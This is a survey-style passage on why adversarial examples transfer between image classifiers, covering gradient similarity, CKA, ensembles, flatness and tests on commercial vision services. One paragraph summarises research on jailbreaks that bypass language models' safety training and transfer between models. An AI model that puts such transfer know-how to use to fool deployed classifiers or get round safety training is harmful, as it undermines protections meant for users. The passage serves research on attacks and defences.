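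Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. They looked for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign a chosen label to 20 images of another class. Input perturbations fooled new networks about as often as they fooled the surrogates used to find them, or slightly less often. Activation perturbations worked on the surrogates but rarely on new networks. They occasionally succeeded in the first layer, where the networks' representations may have diverged least.

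The perturbations were large, with limits from 0.25 to 1.0 per value. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest limit was about four times the usual 16/255, so the input perturbations may have contained visible features of the chosen class. Adding more surrogates made no clear difference, unlike in most work on ensembles.

Perturbations of activations did transfer between language models that the researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model. The average cosine between these models' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that ignores rotations, separated the two groups less well. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned models but also reached about 0.99 for some independent pairs. This makes sense because a perturbation of activations depends on the coordinates that CKA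 ignores. For a similar reason, *PRISM* (2026) learns a linear map between two language models' activations before transferring a direction from one to the other.

Gupta and colleagues use the same idea to explain why two earlier studies could not get image attacks to transfer between vision-language models, even though text attacks do transfer. In many of these models, a separately trained adapter converts the image into activations for the language model, so perturbing the image is much like perturbing the activations. This explanation can't apply to every image attack, because perturbations that Liu, Chen and colleagues made with CLIP changed what GPT-4o reported in a picture. Those attacks aimed to change which object the model recognised, and may have depended more on features that image encoders share.

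### Measured similarity and transfer

The most direct comparison for image classifiers found no consistent link between similarity and transfer. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) used CKA to measure the similarity between 20 convolutional networks and compared it with transfer rates for 14 attack settings. There was a possible correlation for some AlexNet, VGG and DenseNet models, but none for ResNet and RegNet models, and no attack showed a correlation across all models. The similarity scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, which would make a correlation hard to detect.

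A decision tree that used CKA and the number of layers in each network predicted transfer rates accurately for some attacks. But those rates averaged 92% to 94% with a standard deviation of about three points, so always predicting the average would also have been accurate.

The reported transfer rates are puzzling. Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation transferred over 90% of the time, compared with 46% for an ordinary untargeted multi-step attack and 75% for its targeted version. Other studies found that the smallest perturbations and targeted attacks transfer worst. The figures would make more sense as the share of images that the target still classified correctly, although the paper labels them success rates. Reversing them would still not produce a correlation, because it would change only the sign, and Klause and Bunzel looked at the correlation's strength regardless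 of sign.

Language models show a clearer link. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 380 source-target pairs from 20 models, using attacks meant to bypass safety training. They counted two models as similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together. They measured transfer by how well an attack's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. We would expect this if similar representations are one cause of transfer but not the only one. The researchers averaged the two directions for each pair, so their result cannot explain why transfer changes when surrogate and target swap roles.

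Angell and colleagues also made two models' representations more alike by training one to imitate the other's answers to harmless prompts, and the training improved transfer between them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but imitation also makes the models' outputs more alike, and that alone could improve transfer.

*AnchorRep* (2026) proposes the opposite intervention, a defence that pushes models' representations apart. Gupta and colleagues' proof implies that such a defence can block input attacks only if it also changes how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Changing only the internal coordinates would lower some similarity scores without affecting transfer.

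## How well do the theories predict transfer in practice?

An attacker might want to predict whether one altered image will fool a particular system, how often a whole set of images will, or which of two surrogates would be better to build. Some of these predictions are harder than others. If examples made on one surrogate fool a target 60% of the time and those made on another fool it 40% of the time, the attacker can use these rates to choose the first surrogate, but not to identify which of its images will work.

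### Will one example fool one model?

Katzir and Elovici consider attackers for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low, such as someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport. In their MNIST experiment, where the surrogate and the 100 targets differed only in their random starting weights, the average example fooled 8% of the targets. When they repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with VGG-19 networks, making 100 examples from each of 100 images, the average example fooled 36% of the targets.

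They then tested how much transfer depends on the surrogate's starting weights. They trained two surrogates that differed only in those weights, made matching examples on both with identical attack settings, and checked whether the two examples in each pair had the same result on each target. The results agreed 80% of the time, but mostly because both examples failed to fool the target. When they left out examples that fooled no target, agreement dropped to 27%.

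That figure sounds worse than it is. If it excludes attempts in which both examples failed, the two percentages imply that about 17% of attempts succeeded. Two surrogates succeeding at random at that rate would agree on only about 10% of the remaining attempts.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that predicting individual cases is practically impossible, but their own figures allow a more optimistic reading. Let $p$ be the share of targets that an example fools, and $\bar p$ the average of $p$ over all examples. If an attacker knew $p$ for each example, it would account for this share of the variation in individual outcomes:

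$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, $p$ had a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.45, so the share is about 88%. Most examples must have fooled either nearly all the targets or nearly none. An attacker who knew the target's architecture and training data could therefore train several copies of the target, test each example on them, and predict fairly well whether it would fool another copy. On MNIST the share is only 44%.

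The guess is good only if the copies resemble the target. In their last experiment, the researchers tried the MNIST examples on 100 random forests instead of neural networks. The examples fooled 74% of the forests on average, but an example's success on networks explained only about 6% of the variation in success on forests (a correlation of 0.24). We would expect this from Yao and colleagues' theory, because an average over a sample of models is a poor guide to models from another population.

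### Ranking the examples

An attacker with many images to choose from can manage without certainty, as long as the most promising ones come first. Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, looked for properties that could help with this in a study of four commercial services, run by Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They combined different surrogates with nine attacks in 180 settings and used 200 images for each of two tasks, recognising objects and classifying faces as male or female. (Google's service did not offer the second task.)

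The surrogate's confidence in its wrong answer helps predict transfer. Transfer success rose almost linearly with the gap between the probabilities of the surrogate's top two labels, but it did not rise reliably with the gap between their raw scores, which some attacks are designed to enlarge. The raw-score gap is a poor measure to compare across surrogates because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes the gap ten times as large without changing any labels.

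Examples also succeeded at least as often when the surrogate had misclassified the original image. This is harder to interpret, because the commercial service may have misclassified it too, in which case the attack made no difference. The definition of transfer in *TRS* excludes such cases.

### Average rates on commercial services

Scoring these services is difficult because they return several labels per image, from lists that differ from ImageNet's. Mao and colleagues decided by hand which labels to accept for each class, such as "sports" for a baseball, and ignored labels below a confidence threshold. They counted an attack as successful if no accepted label remained. Averaged over all settings with ResNet surrogates, attacks succeeded 23.2% of the time on Google's service, 19.3% on Baidu's, 7.1% on Amazon's and 6.4% on Alibaba's. The researchers warn against ranking the services by these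 figures, which depend on the chosen classes and thresholds.

They then used regression to see what explained the differences in success between settings. The table shows the share of the variation explained as they added factors.

| Factors included | Objects, correct label lost | Female faces labelled male | Male faces labelled female |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service attacked | 64.5% | 15.0% | 35.2% |
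| Also pre-training and training data | 65.6% | 21.8% | 39.5% |
| Also attack method | 89.9% | 55.8% | 53.1% |
| Also surrogate's depth | 89.9% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Also combinations of surrogate factors | 90.2% | 60.0% | 57.5% |

Mao and colleagues call the interaction between surrogate factors "highly chaotic", and its direction is inconsistent. For objects, combining pre-training with data augmentation gave a worse result than their separate effects would suggest, but for male faces it gave a better one. However, the interactions matter little, adding at most 2.5 percentage points to the variation explained.

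This can be consistent with the controlled experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which the surrogate's smoothness and gradient similarity explained most of the variation, because those regressions held the target and the attack budget fixed. Suppose three surrogates fool one target 10%, 12% and 14% of the time and another target 50%, 52% and 54% of the time. A theory of surrogates could rank the three perfectly on both targets, even though the choice of surrogate accounts for less than 1% of the overall variation. The commercial study also varied the surrogates' training in only a few ways and measured neither smoothness nor gradient similarity, so it doesn't test the theory that these two factors matter.

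It does count against simpler rules. Pre-training made the surrogates about five percentage points more accurate, but on objects it lowered the untargeted success rate by 1.8 points, while the services returned the surrogate's wrong label 2.0 points more often. The researchers conclude that "model similarity" is too vague to predict transfer, since greater similarity should have improved both. I think the problem is using one number for both kinds of attack. An untargeted attack depends on the gradient of the loss for the true label, and a targeted attack depends on the gradient for another label, so alignment can improve for one and worsen for the other.

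On faces, pre-training helped in both directions. Mao and colleagues suggest that the simpler task explains the difference, but they also retrained the whole network for faces and only its last layer for objects.

No family of architectures was best overall, and deeper surrogates were not consistently better or worse. ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers were equally good surrogates on objects, while VGG-16 was better than VGG-11, VGG-13 or VGG-19 by nearly eight points.

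The services returned the surrogate's wrong label in 3% to 10% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence against Liu and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks almost never transfer, but seven of the nine attacks were untargeted, so the attacker had usually not chosen the label in advance. A service that returns several labels might also have included that wrong label for the unaltered image.

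The comparison could not include the length of the target's gradient, a central quantity in the theory of Demontis and colleagues, because the services don't provide their gradients. In a separate test on a local VGG-16, examples where the target had a longer gradient tended to transfer better, as the theory predicts.

### Transfer to classifiers with hand-designed features

Older image classifiers provide a further test, since they don't learn their features. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) made adversarial examples on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 and tried them on five older classifiers: nearest neighbours, a decision tree, two support vector machines and a small neural network. These classifiers see only the output of HOG, a descriptor that divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges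 in each cell run in each direction.

Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. If this is adversarial transfer, the models need not share an architecture or even a way of learning features. The result would then fit explanations based on patterns in the data, since edges matter to both kinds of model.

However, the experiment's design makes the size of the effect hard to judge. The researchers appear to have trained the classifiers on clean images and then tested them on altered versions of the same images. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training images, so it matches an unaltered one to itself. This inflates its clean accuracy, and almost any change to the images would lower it. On clean images held out from training, the four older classifiers were only 23% to 41% accurate. Testing the classifiers on images with random noise of the same size as the attack's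 changes would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the attack.

On the four older classifiers, one-step FGSM did more damage than a ten-step attack in every comparison. Mao and colleagues found the same ordering on commercial services. Both groups suspect that the longer attack fits the surrogate too closely, but the two attacks also differ in how much they change the image.

### Equal pixel limits, unequal perturbations

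FGSM normally changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. A multi-step attack may leave many pixels short of the limit, and an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation uses far less of the allowed change. Perturbations made under the same per-pixel limit can therefore differ greatly in $\ell_2$ length.

In the commercial study, the correlation between a perturbation's $\ell_2$ length and untargeted success exceeded 0.8, while the correlation with its largest pixel change was at most 0.41. Under the first-order formula, longer perturbations would have an advantage even if their directions were no better, so FGSM's lead doesn't show that its directions transfer better.

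Mao and colleagues tested length more directly with random noise that raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. They tried up to 1,000 noise patterns per image and stopped when one fooled the surrogate. The resulting images fooled Google's service 39.1% of the time, Baidu's 36.7%, Alibaba's 25.4% and Amazon's 16.5%. These rates were higher than those of many of the gradient-based attacks. Some of this success probably came from damage to the picture, since changes of this size were already faintly visible. The paper doesn't test noise that failed to fool the surrogate, so it can't separate damage from transfer.

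### Shared data, labels and architectures

Most laboratory tests also give the attacker information that a real attacker would lack. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) lists 18 earlier methods. In nearly all the tests of those methods, the surrogate and target shared both training data and class labels.

One study measured how much transfer improves when surrogates share the targets' data and classes. It collected about two million images from Flickr and Google's search engine and trained surrogates on a cleaned subset with 2, 14 or 25 classes. It then trained a network to generate perturbations that fooled these surrogates, and tested the perturbations on three ImageNet models. With four surrogates, two of them VGG networks, the targets' accuracy fell by 57.1 percentage points. It fell by 67.5 points when the surrogates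 were ImageNet models with the same 1,000 classes as the targets. For two other groups of surrogates, sharing data and classes increased the drop by 4 and 14 points.

The comparison doesn't separate the images from the class list, because both changed together. The number of classes seems to matter a good deal by itself. With three surrogates trained on the collected images, the drop in accuracy was 33.6 points for 2 classes, 40.3 for 14 and 53.9 for 25. (With another group of four surrogates, 14 classes did slightly better than 25.)

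The attacker in this study still had one advantage, because every surrogate except DenseNet-121 came from the same architecture family as one of the targets, which were a ResNet, a VGG and a MobileNet. The "pure black-box setting" in the title therefore applies to the data and labels, but not fully to the architectures.

However, models with related architectures aren't always the easiest to fool. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes ten attacks designed for vision transformers. In eight of them, the examples fooled VGG-16 more often than they fooled any of the three other transformers tested. So when examples made on ResNet-50 fool VGG-16 far more often than ViT, part of the gap may be because VGG-16 is easy to fool whichever model the examples were made on. A measure of similarity between two models wouldn't reflect this, but the length of the target's gradient or the distance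 to its decision boundary might.

### What changed when the attacks had equal settings

Papers that introduce an attack often choose their own models, images and attacks for comparison. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred attacks on the same 1,000 images, with the same pixel limit of 16/255 and usually ten steps for untargeted attacks. Some newer methods did worse than older ones. VMI-FGSM, which steadies the gradient by sampling nearby points, had an average success rate of 52.7% across the models, while the later AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM averaged 36.3% and 39.9%.

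The table shows how several attacks linked to the theories performed with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum only | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| Interaction penalty | 59.4% | 14.8% | 28.1% |
| RAP (flatness) | 87.8% | 23.8% | 53.7% |
| PGN (flatness) | 88.7% | 50.1% | 73.6% |
| MEF (flatness) | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| Surrogate retrained towards the data distribution | 96.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
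| OPS (random transformations and perturbations) | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

The interaction penalty is the most striking case. In *Proving Common Mechanisms*, it raised success by 10 to 27 percentage points over an ordinary attack in the cases given earlier, but in this benchmark, adding it to a momentum attack made almost no difference. Momentum may already reduce interactions, as that paper claims, or the penalty may need more steps than the benchmark allowed. Either way, the theory was a poor guide to choosing an attack under these settings.

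CWA, the ensemble attack built on common weaknesses, also did worse than its paper suggests. With four convolutional surrogates, it fooled ViT 23.9% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a basic ensemble attack, and Swin 49.9% of the time, compared with 65.3%.

Flatness does better, although the three flatness attacks differ so much that knowing an attack seeks flatness tells us little about how well it will transfer. Some attacks also compute many gradients per step, and Wang and colleagues recommend that researchers report this extra computation. Without a comparison using the same amount of computation, we can't tell how much of OPS's lead comes from a better idea.

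The benchmark's averages also need careful interpretation because they include the surrogate, ResNet-50. FGSM averages 30.3% and the basic ten-step attack 27.7%, a difference of 2.6 points. Without ResNet-50, which the ten-step attack fools almost every time, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%, a difference of 7 points.

Counting every wrong answer as a success also distorts the results. By that measure, the basic ten-step attack succeeded against the adversarially trained target 39.7% of the time, and the best gradient-based attack reached only 49.7%. Adversarially trained models often misclassify a large share of clean images (about 36% in Awad and colleagues' experiments), so the target would probably have misclassified most of these images without any attack.

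Wang and colleagues point out two further faults that are easy to overlook. Many researchers test perturbed images in full numerical precision, but a real attacker usually has to save them as ordinary image files, which rounds the pixel values. The standard software library also now offers ResNets trained with stronger augmentation, so two papers reporting results for "ResNet-50" may have used differently trained networks.

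### What can be measured without the target?

An attacker with no access to the target can measure all the quantities that depend only on the surrogates, but not those that compare a surrogate with the target.

| Quantity | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Smoothness of the surrogate | Surrogate only |
| Flatness and interaction of a perturbation | Surrogate only |
| Variability of the surrogate's loss, $V$ | Surrogate and data to retrain it |
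| Average loss and variance over an ensemble | Surrogates only |
| Target's gradient length, $S$ | Target |
| Gradient similarity, $R$ | Surrogate and target |
| Difference between the models' losses near an example | Surrogate and target |
| Transferability error | The whole population of models |

This split explains much of how well the theories predict transfer in practice. The measurable quantities can help an attacker choose between surrogates or attacks, because the target is the same for both options, but they can't predict the success rate, which depends heavily on the target. Comparing several surrogates gives indirect evidence about $R$, but only if the target resembles them.

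A defender is in a better position because they have full access to the target, though not to the attacker's surrogate. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way for an organisation to estimate its risk before releasing a model. They argue that nobody can test every possible surrogate, so the organisation should attack its model with adversarial examples made on at least three surrogates, some similar to the model and some dissimilar, and use regression to estimate the overall risk. They measure similarity with CKA and suggest counting scores above about 0.55 as high and below about 0.35 as low.

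The proposal includes no experiments, and its use of CKA to measure similarity is questionable. Its thresholds come from the data of Klause and Bunzel, who found no consistent link between CKA and transfer. The thresholds are also so close to the ends of the range of scores in that data that few pairs of models would count as similar or dissimilar. Testing with varied surrogates is still sensible, but a defender could select them by gradient similarity, which has predicted transfer better than CKA in controlled experiments.

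## Can the frameworks be combined into one theory?

An attacker can measure how well an example works on the surrogates, but not how the target differs from them. One short equation keeps these two things apart. It uses the notation of Yao and colleagues, except that the targets may come from a different population $Q$ than the surrogates' population $P$. For an adversarial example $z$,

$$L_Q(z)=\underbrace{L_E(z)}_{\text{surrogate loss}}+\underbrace{\big[L_P(z)-L_E(z)\big]}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{\big[L_Q(z)-L_P(z)\big]}_{\text{population mismatch}}.$$

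As before, $L_E$ is the average loss on the surrogates and $L_P$ is the expected loss over their population. $L_Q$ is the expected loss over the possible targets. Everything on the right except $L_Q$ cancels, so the equation holds for any models. It is a way to arrange the theories and is not a published theorem, although *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* uses a similar decomposition.

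### A worked case

Suppose $P$ contains four equally likely models and the attacker has two of them as surrogates. Example A has losses of 4 and 3 on the surrogates, 2 and 1 on the other two models, and 2 and 0.5 on two equally likely targets. Example B has losses of 3 and 3 on the surrogates, 2.5 and 2.5 on the other two models, and 2 and 1.5 on the targets.

| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
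| Surrogate loss | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| Sampling error | −1.00 | −0.25 |
| Population mismatch | −1.25 | −1.00 |
| Expected loss on targets | 1.25 | 1.75 |

The attacker would choose A based on surrogate loss alone, but B does better on the targets. The sampling error is usually negative because the attacker picks the example to suit the particular surrogates used.

If the attacker tests A on all four surrogates, the surrogate loss drops to 2.5 and the sampling error drops to zero, but the loss on the targets is still 1.25. Extra surrogates increase the loss on the targets only if they lead the attacker to choose a different example.

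With a single surrogate and a single target, each making up its whole population, the sampling error is zero. The equation then reduces to the split that Fan and colleagues used, and the mismatch is their $D$. The equation also holds for a loss that is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, which makes $L_Q$ the average attack success rate.

### Where each framework fits

A stronger attack raises the surrogate loss. Flatness and interaction are also properties of the example on the surrogates, but they can improve transfer only through the other two terms. An attacker looking for a plateau often accepts a lower surrogate loss, as with example B, in the hope that the loss will drop less on other models.

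The ensemble bound and $V$, the variability that Demontis and colleagues measured by retraining a surrogate on fresh data, both limit the sampling error. If the attacker fixes an example before trying it on $N$ independently trained surrogates, the sampling error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{V/N}$. With $V=0.36$, that is 0.6 for one surrogate and 0.2 for nine. An example optimised on those same surrogates will usually do worse than these figures suggest, but the attacker can estimate its sampling error by testing it on a few surrogates held back from the attack.

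Gradient similarity describes the mismatch for small perturbations. If the attacker takes a step of length $\varepsilon$ along the gradient $\hat g$ of a single surrogate, and the target's gradient is $g$, the mismatch changes by about

$$\varepsilon\big(\|g\|_2\cos\theta-\|\hat g\|_2\big).$$

In the earlier two-pixel example, the gradients had lengths 5 and 1, and the cosine of the angle between them was 0.6. A step of 0.1 changes the mismatch by +0.2 when the target has the longer gradient and by −0.44 when the surrogate does. The mismatch term therefore includes the effect of swapping the two models.

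Explanations based on data and internal features suggest why the mismatch might be small. If both populations have learned the same non-robust features, or arrange their features in similar ways, a perturbation should affect both populations similarly. The theorem about identical multipliers in the manifold attack model describes an extreme case, in which labels change together on every image the theorem covers.

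The surrogate's training determines $P$, so it has no separate term. Changing the training can alter all three terms at once, as well as the example that the attack finds.

The equation doesn't predict anything yet, because it would hold even if the surrogates recognised animals and the targets chose labels at random. To turn it into a theory, we need a way for an attacker to bound the mismatch without access to the target.

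### Borrowing a bound from domain adaptation

Domain adaptation deals with a similar problem, in which a model learns from one kind of data, such as photographs, and has to work on another, such as drawings. Its theorems bound the error on the new data by the error on the old data plus a measure of how much the two kinds differ.

Applying this theory to adversarial examples is not enough to explain transfer. *Domain Invariant Adversarial Learning* (2021) treats clean images as one domain and their adversarial versions as the other, and bounds a model's loss on the adversarial images. This helps to train a robust model, but it compares two sets of images rather than two sets of models.

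Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, apply the idea to models. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of all classifiers that do well on a task, including the surrogate $h_s$ and the target $h_b$, and let $f_t$ be the rule that gives every image the attacker's chosen label. Write $\mathcal E(h,h')$ for how much two classifiers disagree on the adversarial examples, and $\hat{\mathcal E}$ for its estimate from a sample. With high probability,

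$$\mathcal E(h_b,f_t)\le\hat{\mathcal E}(h_s,f_t)+\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\hat{\mathcal E}(h,h')+\Omega,$$

where $\Omega$ is a minor term. The argument is short. If the attack works on the surrogate but not on the target, the two must disagree, and they cannot disagree more than the two most different classifiers in $\mathcal H$. For instance, if the attack fails on the surrogate for 10% of images and no two classifiers disagree on more than 25%, it fails on the target for at most about 35%.

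The right-hand side does not depend on the target, as the equation requires. But because the bound holds for every classifier in $\mathcal H$, it can never be lower than the attack's failure rate on the one that is hardest to fool. If $\mathcal H$ contains even one accurate classifier that the attack never fools, the bound allows a failure rate of 100% on every target.

Less extreme sets of models have the same problem. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the basic ten-step attack on ResNet-50 failed 92.5% of the time on ViT and 63.5% on VGG-16. An untargeted version of the bound for a set containing both models would have to allow a failure rate of at least 92.5% for VGG-16 too.

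Nobody can search all of $\mathcal H$, so Zhao and colleagues train two networks to classify clean images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible on the adversarial examples. At the same time, they train a generator to produce examples that fool both networks and reduce the disagreement. They report especially large gains when the surrogate and target differ a lot, as with a VGG surrogate and a ResNet target.

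It's a sensible way to make an example less dependent on one model. But the disagreement between two trained networks may underestimate the maximum, since another pair may disagree more. The target's failure rate can therefore exceed the number the theorem gives when this disagreement is substituted for the maximum.

*Seeking Flat Minima* takes the maximum over examples instead of models. In its simplest version, for losses between 0 and 1, the mismatch on an example is at most the largest mismatch on any example that works at least as well on the surrogates, up to a chosen threshold, which is true of any maximum. Another version halves the weight of this maximum but adds about 2.2 times the threshold. Both versions need the targets' losses, and the paper calls these terms "intractable".

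Its bound for the surrogate population combines flatness with the number of surrogates, but it is very loose. For 224 × 224 colour images, 64 surrogates and a budget equal to the neighbourhood's radius, the sampling part alone is about 20, while the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing that part below 1 would require more than 26,000 surrogates.

*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* borrows its discrepancy term from domain generalisation, where the new kind of data is unknown during training, and the term has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not deal directly with the differences between convolutional networks and transformers, where a limit on the mismatch would be most useful.

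The attack in *Seeking Flat Minima* points to a more usable assumption. It draws surrogates from four groups: convolutional networks and transformer-like networks, each with and without adversarial training. It also saves several versions of each network during training, for some variety within each group.

Suppose the target comes from one of the four groups, in the same way as the surrogates, and an example fools 90% of models on average across the groups. Even if it fools every model in three of them, it must fool 60% of the models in the fourth. An average of 75% guarantees nothing, because the attack could fail completely on one group. The attacker can get a more precise figure by testing held-back models from each group and taking the lowest success rate. The attacker can measure all of this without the target, but can't confirm that the target belongs to one of the groups.

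### The frameworks against the facts

In the table below, a framework explains a fact if its mechanism predicts the fact. It permits a fact if it is compatible with the fact but needs a further assumption to predict it. A framework missing from a row does not address that fact. "Features" means the account based on internal representations and superposition.

| Fact | Explained by | Permitted by |
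|---|---|---|
| Models trained on separate images share adversarial examples | Data: both sets contain the same predictive patterns | Gradients: they may align, but the formula doesn't say why. Features: similar data can produce similar arrangements |
| Fooled models often give the same wrong label | Data: a shared feature pushes both towards one label | Features: shared interference could favour the same label |
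| Examples fool decision trees | None | Data: trees can use the same patterns. Manifold: the theorem needs no gradients |
| ResNet-50 examples fool VGG-16 far more often than ViT | None | Gradients: ViT's may align less or be shorter. Ensembles: ViT may belong to another population. Features: ViT may arrange them differently |
| Inaccurate surrogates can work | Manifold: the multipliers have to match, not the surrogate's accuracy | Gradients: accuracy does not appear in the formula |
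| Targeted attacks transfer less | None | Gradients: alignment depends on the label. Data: the attack has to add one particular pattern |
| Swapping surrogate and target changes the rate | Gradients: the length of the target's gradient affects the rise in loss | Flatness and interaction: both depend on which model is the surrogate |
| Several surrogates work better than one | Gradients: averaging cancels what the surrogates don't share. Ensembles: the sampling error tends to shrink | Data: a weakness common to many models is more likely to come from the data |
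| A little adversarial training helps and a lot can hurt | Surrogate training: curvature drops early while similarity keeps falling | Features: the training can change how networks store them |
| Some examples fail to transfer between nearly identical networks | None | Gradients: alignment can vary between images. Data: some examples use no shared feature |

Thresholds close to the edge of the pixel range explain the decision tree results, but this explanation isn't part of any general framework. The ViT row is the most troublesome. Three frameworks could explain the gap by a larger mismatch, but none predicts that the mismatch would be larger for ViT than for VGG-16.

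The manifold attack model also has a worse record than its entries suggest, because identical multipliers would rule out several of the other facts.

### Can the assumptions hold together?

Different rows rely on different frameworks, so a combined theory requires the frameworks' assumptions to hold for the same models. Some of these assumptions directly conflict with each other.

The bounds in *TRS* assume that a model's gradient changes gradually, but the manifold attack model violates this assumption at natural images. In the earlier example in the plane, with $r=0.05$ and an image inside the learned region of its class, the model's output rises at a rate of 40 per unit of height just below the line of natural images and falls at the same rate just above it. The output has a sharp ridge at the natural image, so it has no gradient there, and gradient similarity is undefined.

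Squaring the distance would smooth out the ridge, but the gradient at the image would then be zero, so it would still have no direction to compare. We could join the two theories only by comparing gradients at points away from the natural images.

Identical multipliers are compatible with a shared population of surrogates and targets, but they leave nothing for the ensemble theory to explain. If we count wrong labels instead of measuring loss, the sampling error and the mismatch would both be zero with any number of surrogates, even one, on the images that the theorem covers.

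Worst-case gradient similarity is also logically compatible with a shared population, but $L_P$ and $L_Q$ are averages over models, while the lower bounds use the least similar gradients at any image. One image with opposite gradients would lower the minimum to −1 but hardly affect average transfer over a large dataset. A combined theory would have to replace the minimum with some kind of average.

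In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained with SAM and input Jacobian regularisation was a much better surrogate for attacking an ordinarily trained VGG-16 than an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 was. Training the surrogate less like the target therefore improved transfer. This creates a difficulty for the assumption that surrogates and targets must come from the same population, under which the natural choice is a surrogate trained exactly like the target.

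The three-term equation allows this. A smoother surrogate may have fewer peculiarities, so the attack loses less to sampling error, and that gain can outweigh any increase in mismatch. Statisticians make a similar trade when they accept a slightly biased estimate because it varies less. Nobody seems to have measured the two terms separately for these surrogates. A lab could do so by training many networks with each method, making an adversarial example on one, and comparing its loss on that network, on others trained the same way, and on the targets.

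### Published attempts at unification

Researchers have also tried to combine the known results, mostly by classifying attacks. In their survey, Gu and colleagues write a large class of attacks as variations on one formula:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E_T\big[\ell\big(f_s(T(x+\delta)),y\big)\big].$$

An attack can change the random transformation $T$, the loss $\ell$, the surrogate $f_s$ or the method of finding the maximum. The formula describes how these attacks work, but it doesn't include the target model, so it can't explain why they transfer. The survey also puts attacks that train a generator in a separate category.

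The survey's measures of transfer do take the target model into account. One, from earlier work by Liang and colleagues, divides the change a transferred perturbation makes in the target's output by the change a white-box perturbation makes. For small steps, the cosine that Demontis and colleagues use estimates a similar ratio from the gradients.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare their two factors, smoothness and gradient similarity, with nine earlier conclusions. They report a full or partial conflict with five, including the advice to attack many surrogates from the neighbourhood of a single trained network. When that network was already a very good surrogate, adding its neighbours could make transfer worse. In the three-term equation, the neighbours would belong to a different and perhaps worse population $P$.

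Their account connects more findings than most, but it mainly concerns the surrogate, and it leaves open why SAM made gradients more similar.

The framework in *Seeking Flat Minima* (2025) is closer to a unified theory because it includes the target. In its notation, a low loss means a successful attack, and the loss on targets is at most

$$\text{loss on surrogates}+\text{regularisation}+\eta\,D_\phi(P_{\text{target}}\,\|\,P_{\text{surrogate}})+\text{constant}.$$

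Here $D_\phi$ is a divergence between the two populations of models, and $\eta$ is its weight. The paper assigns existing attacks to these terms. Momentum, SVRE and attacks on middle layers reduce the loss on surrogates. RAP, PGN, TPA and CWA add regularisation, mostly to encourage some form of flatness. According to the paper, random resizing and shifting reduce the divergence because they make one surrogate behave like many.

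This covers the random transformations that the interaction proofs left out. But the divergence is a poor measure of how differently two populations respond to an attack. One common choice, the total variation distance, equals 1 whenever the populations have no model in common, even if their models behave similarly. A population of ResNets is therefore as far from a population of VGG networks as from a population of transformers.

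Total variation also gives the same distance in both directions, but transfer rates can differ by direction. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, RAP examples made on Inception-v3 fooled ViT-B/16 23.7% of the time, while those made on ViT-B/16 fooled Inception-v3 73.5% of the time. The paper's own discrepancy is better suited to this asymmetry because it compares losses on adversarial examples, but an attacker can't compute it.

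The classification is also based on what each attack changes, not on measurements of the three terms. Random resizing might bring a ResNet's behaviour closer to a transformer's, or it might only smooth the ResNet's loss. To find out, researchers could make adversarial examples on other models and check whether randomly resizing the ResNet's input brings its losses on those examples closer to a transformer's.
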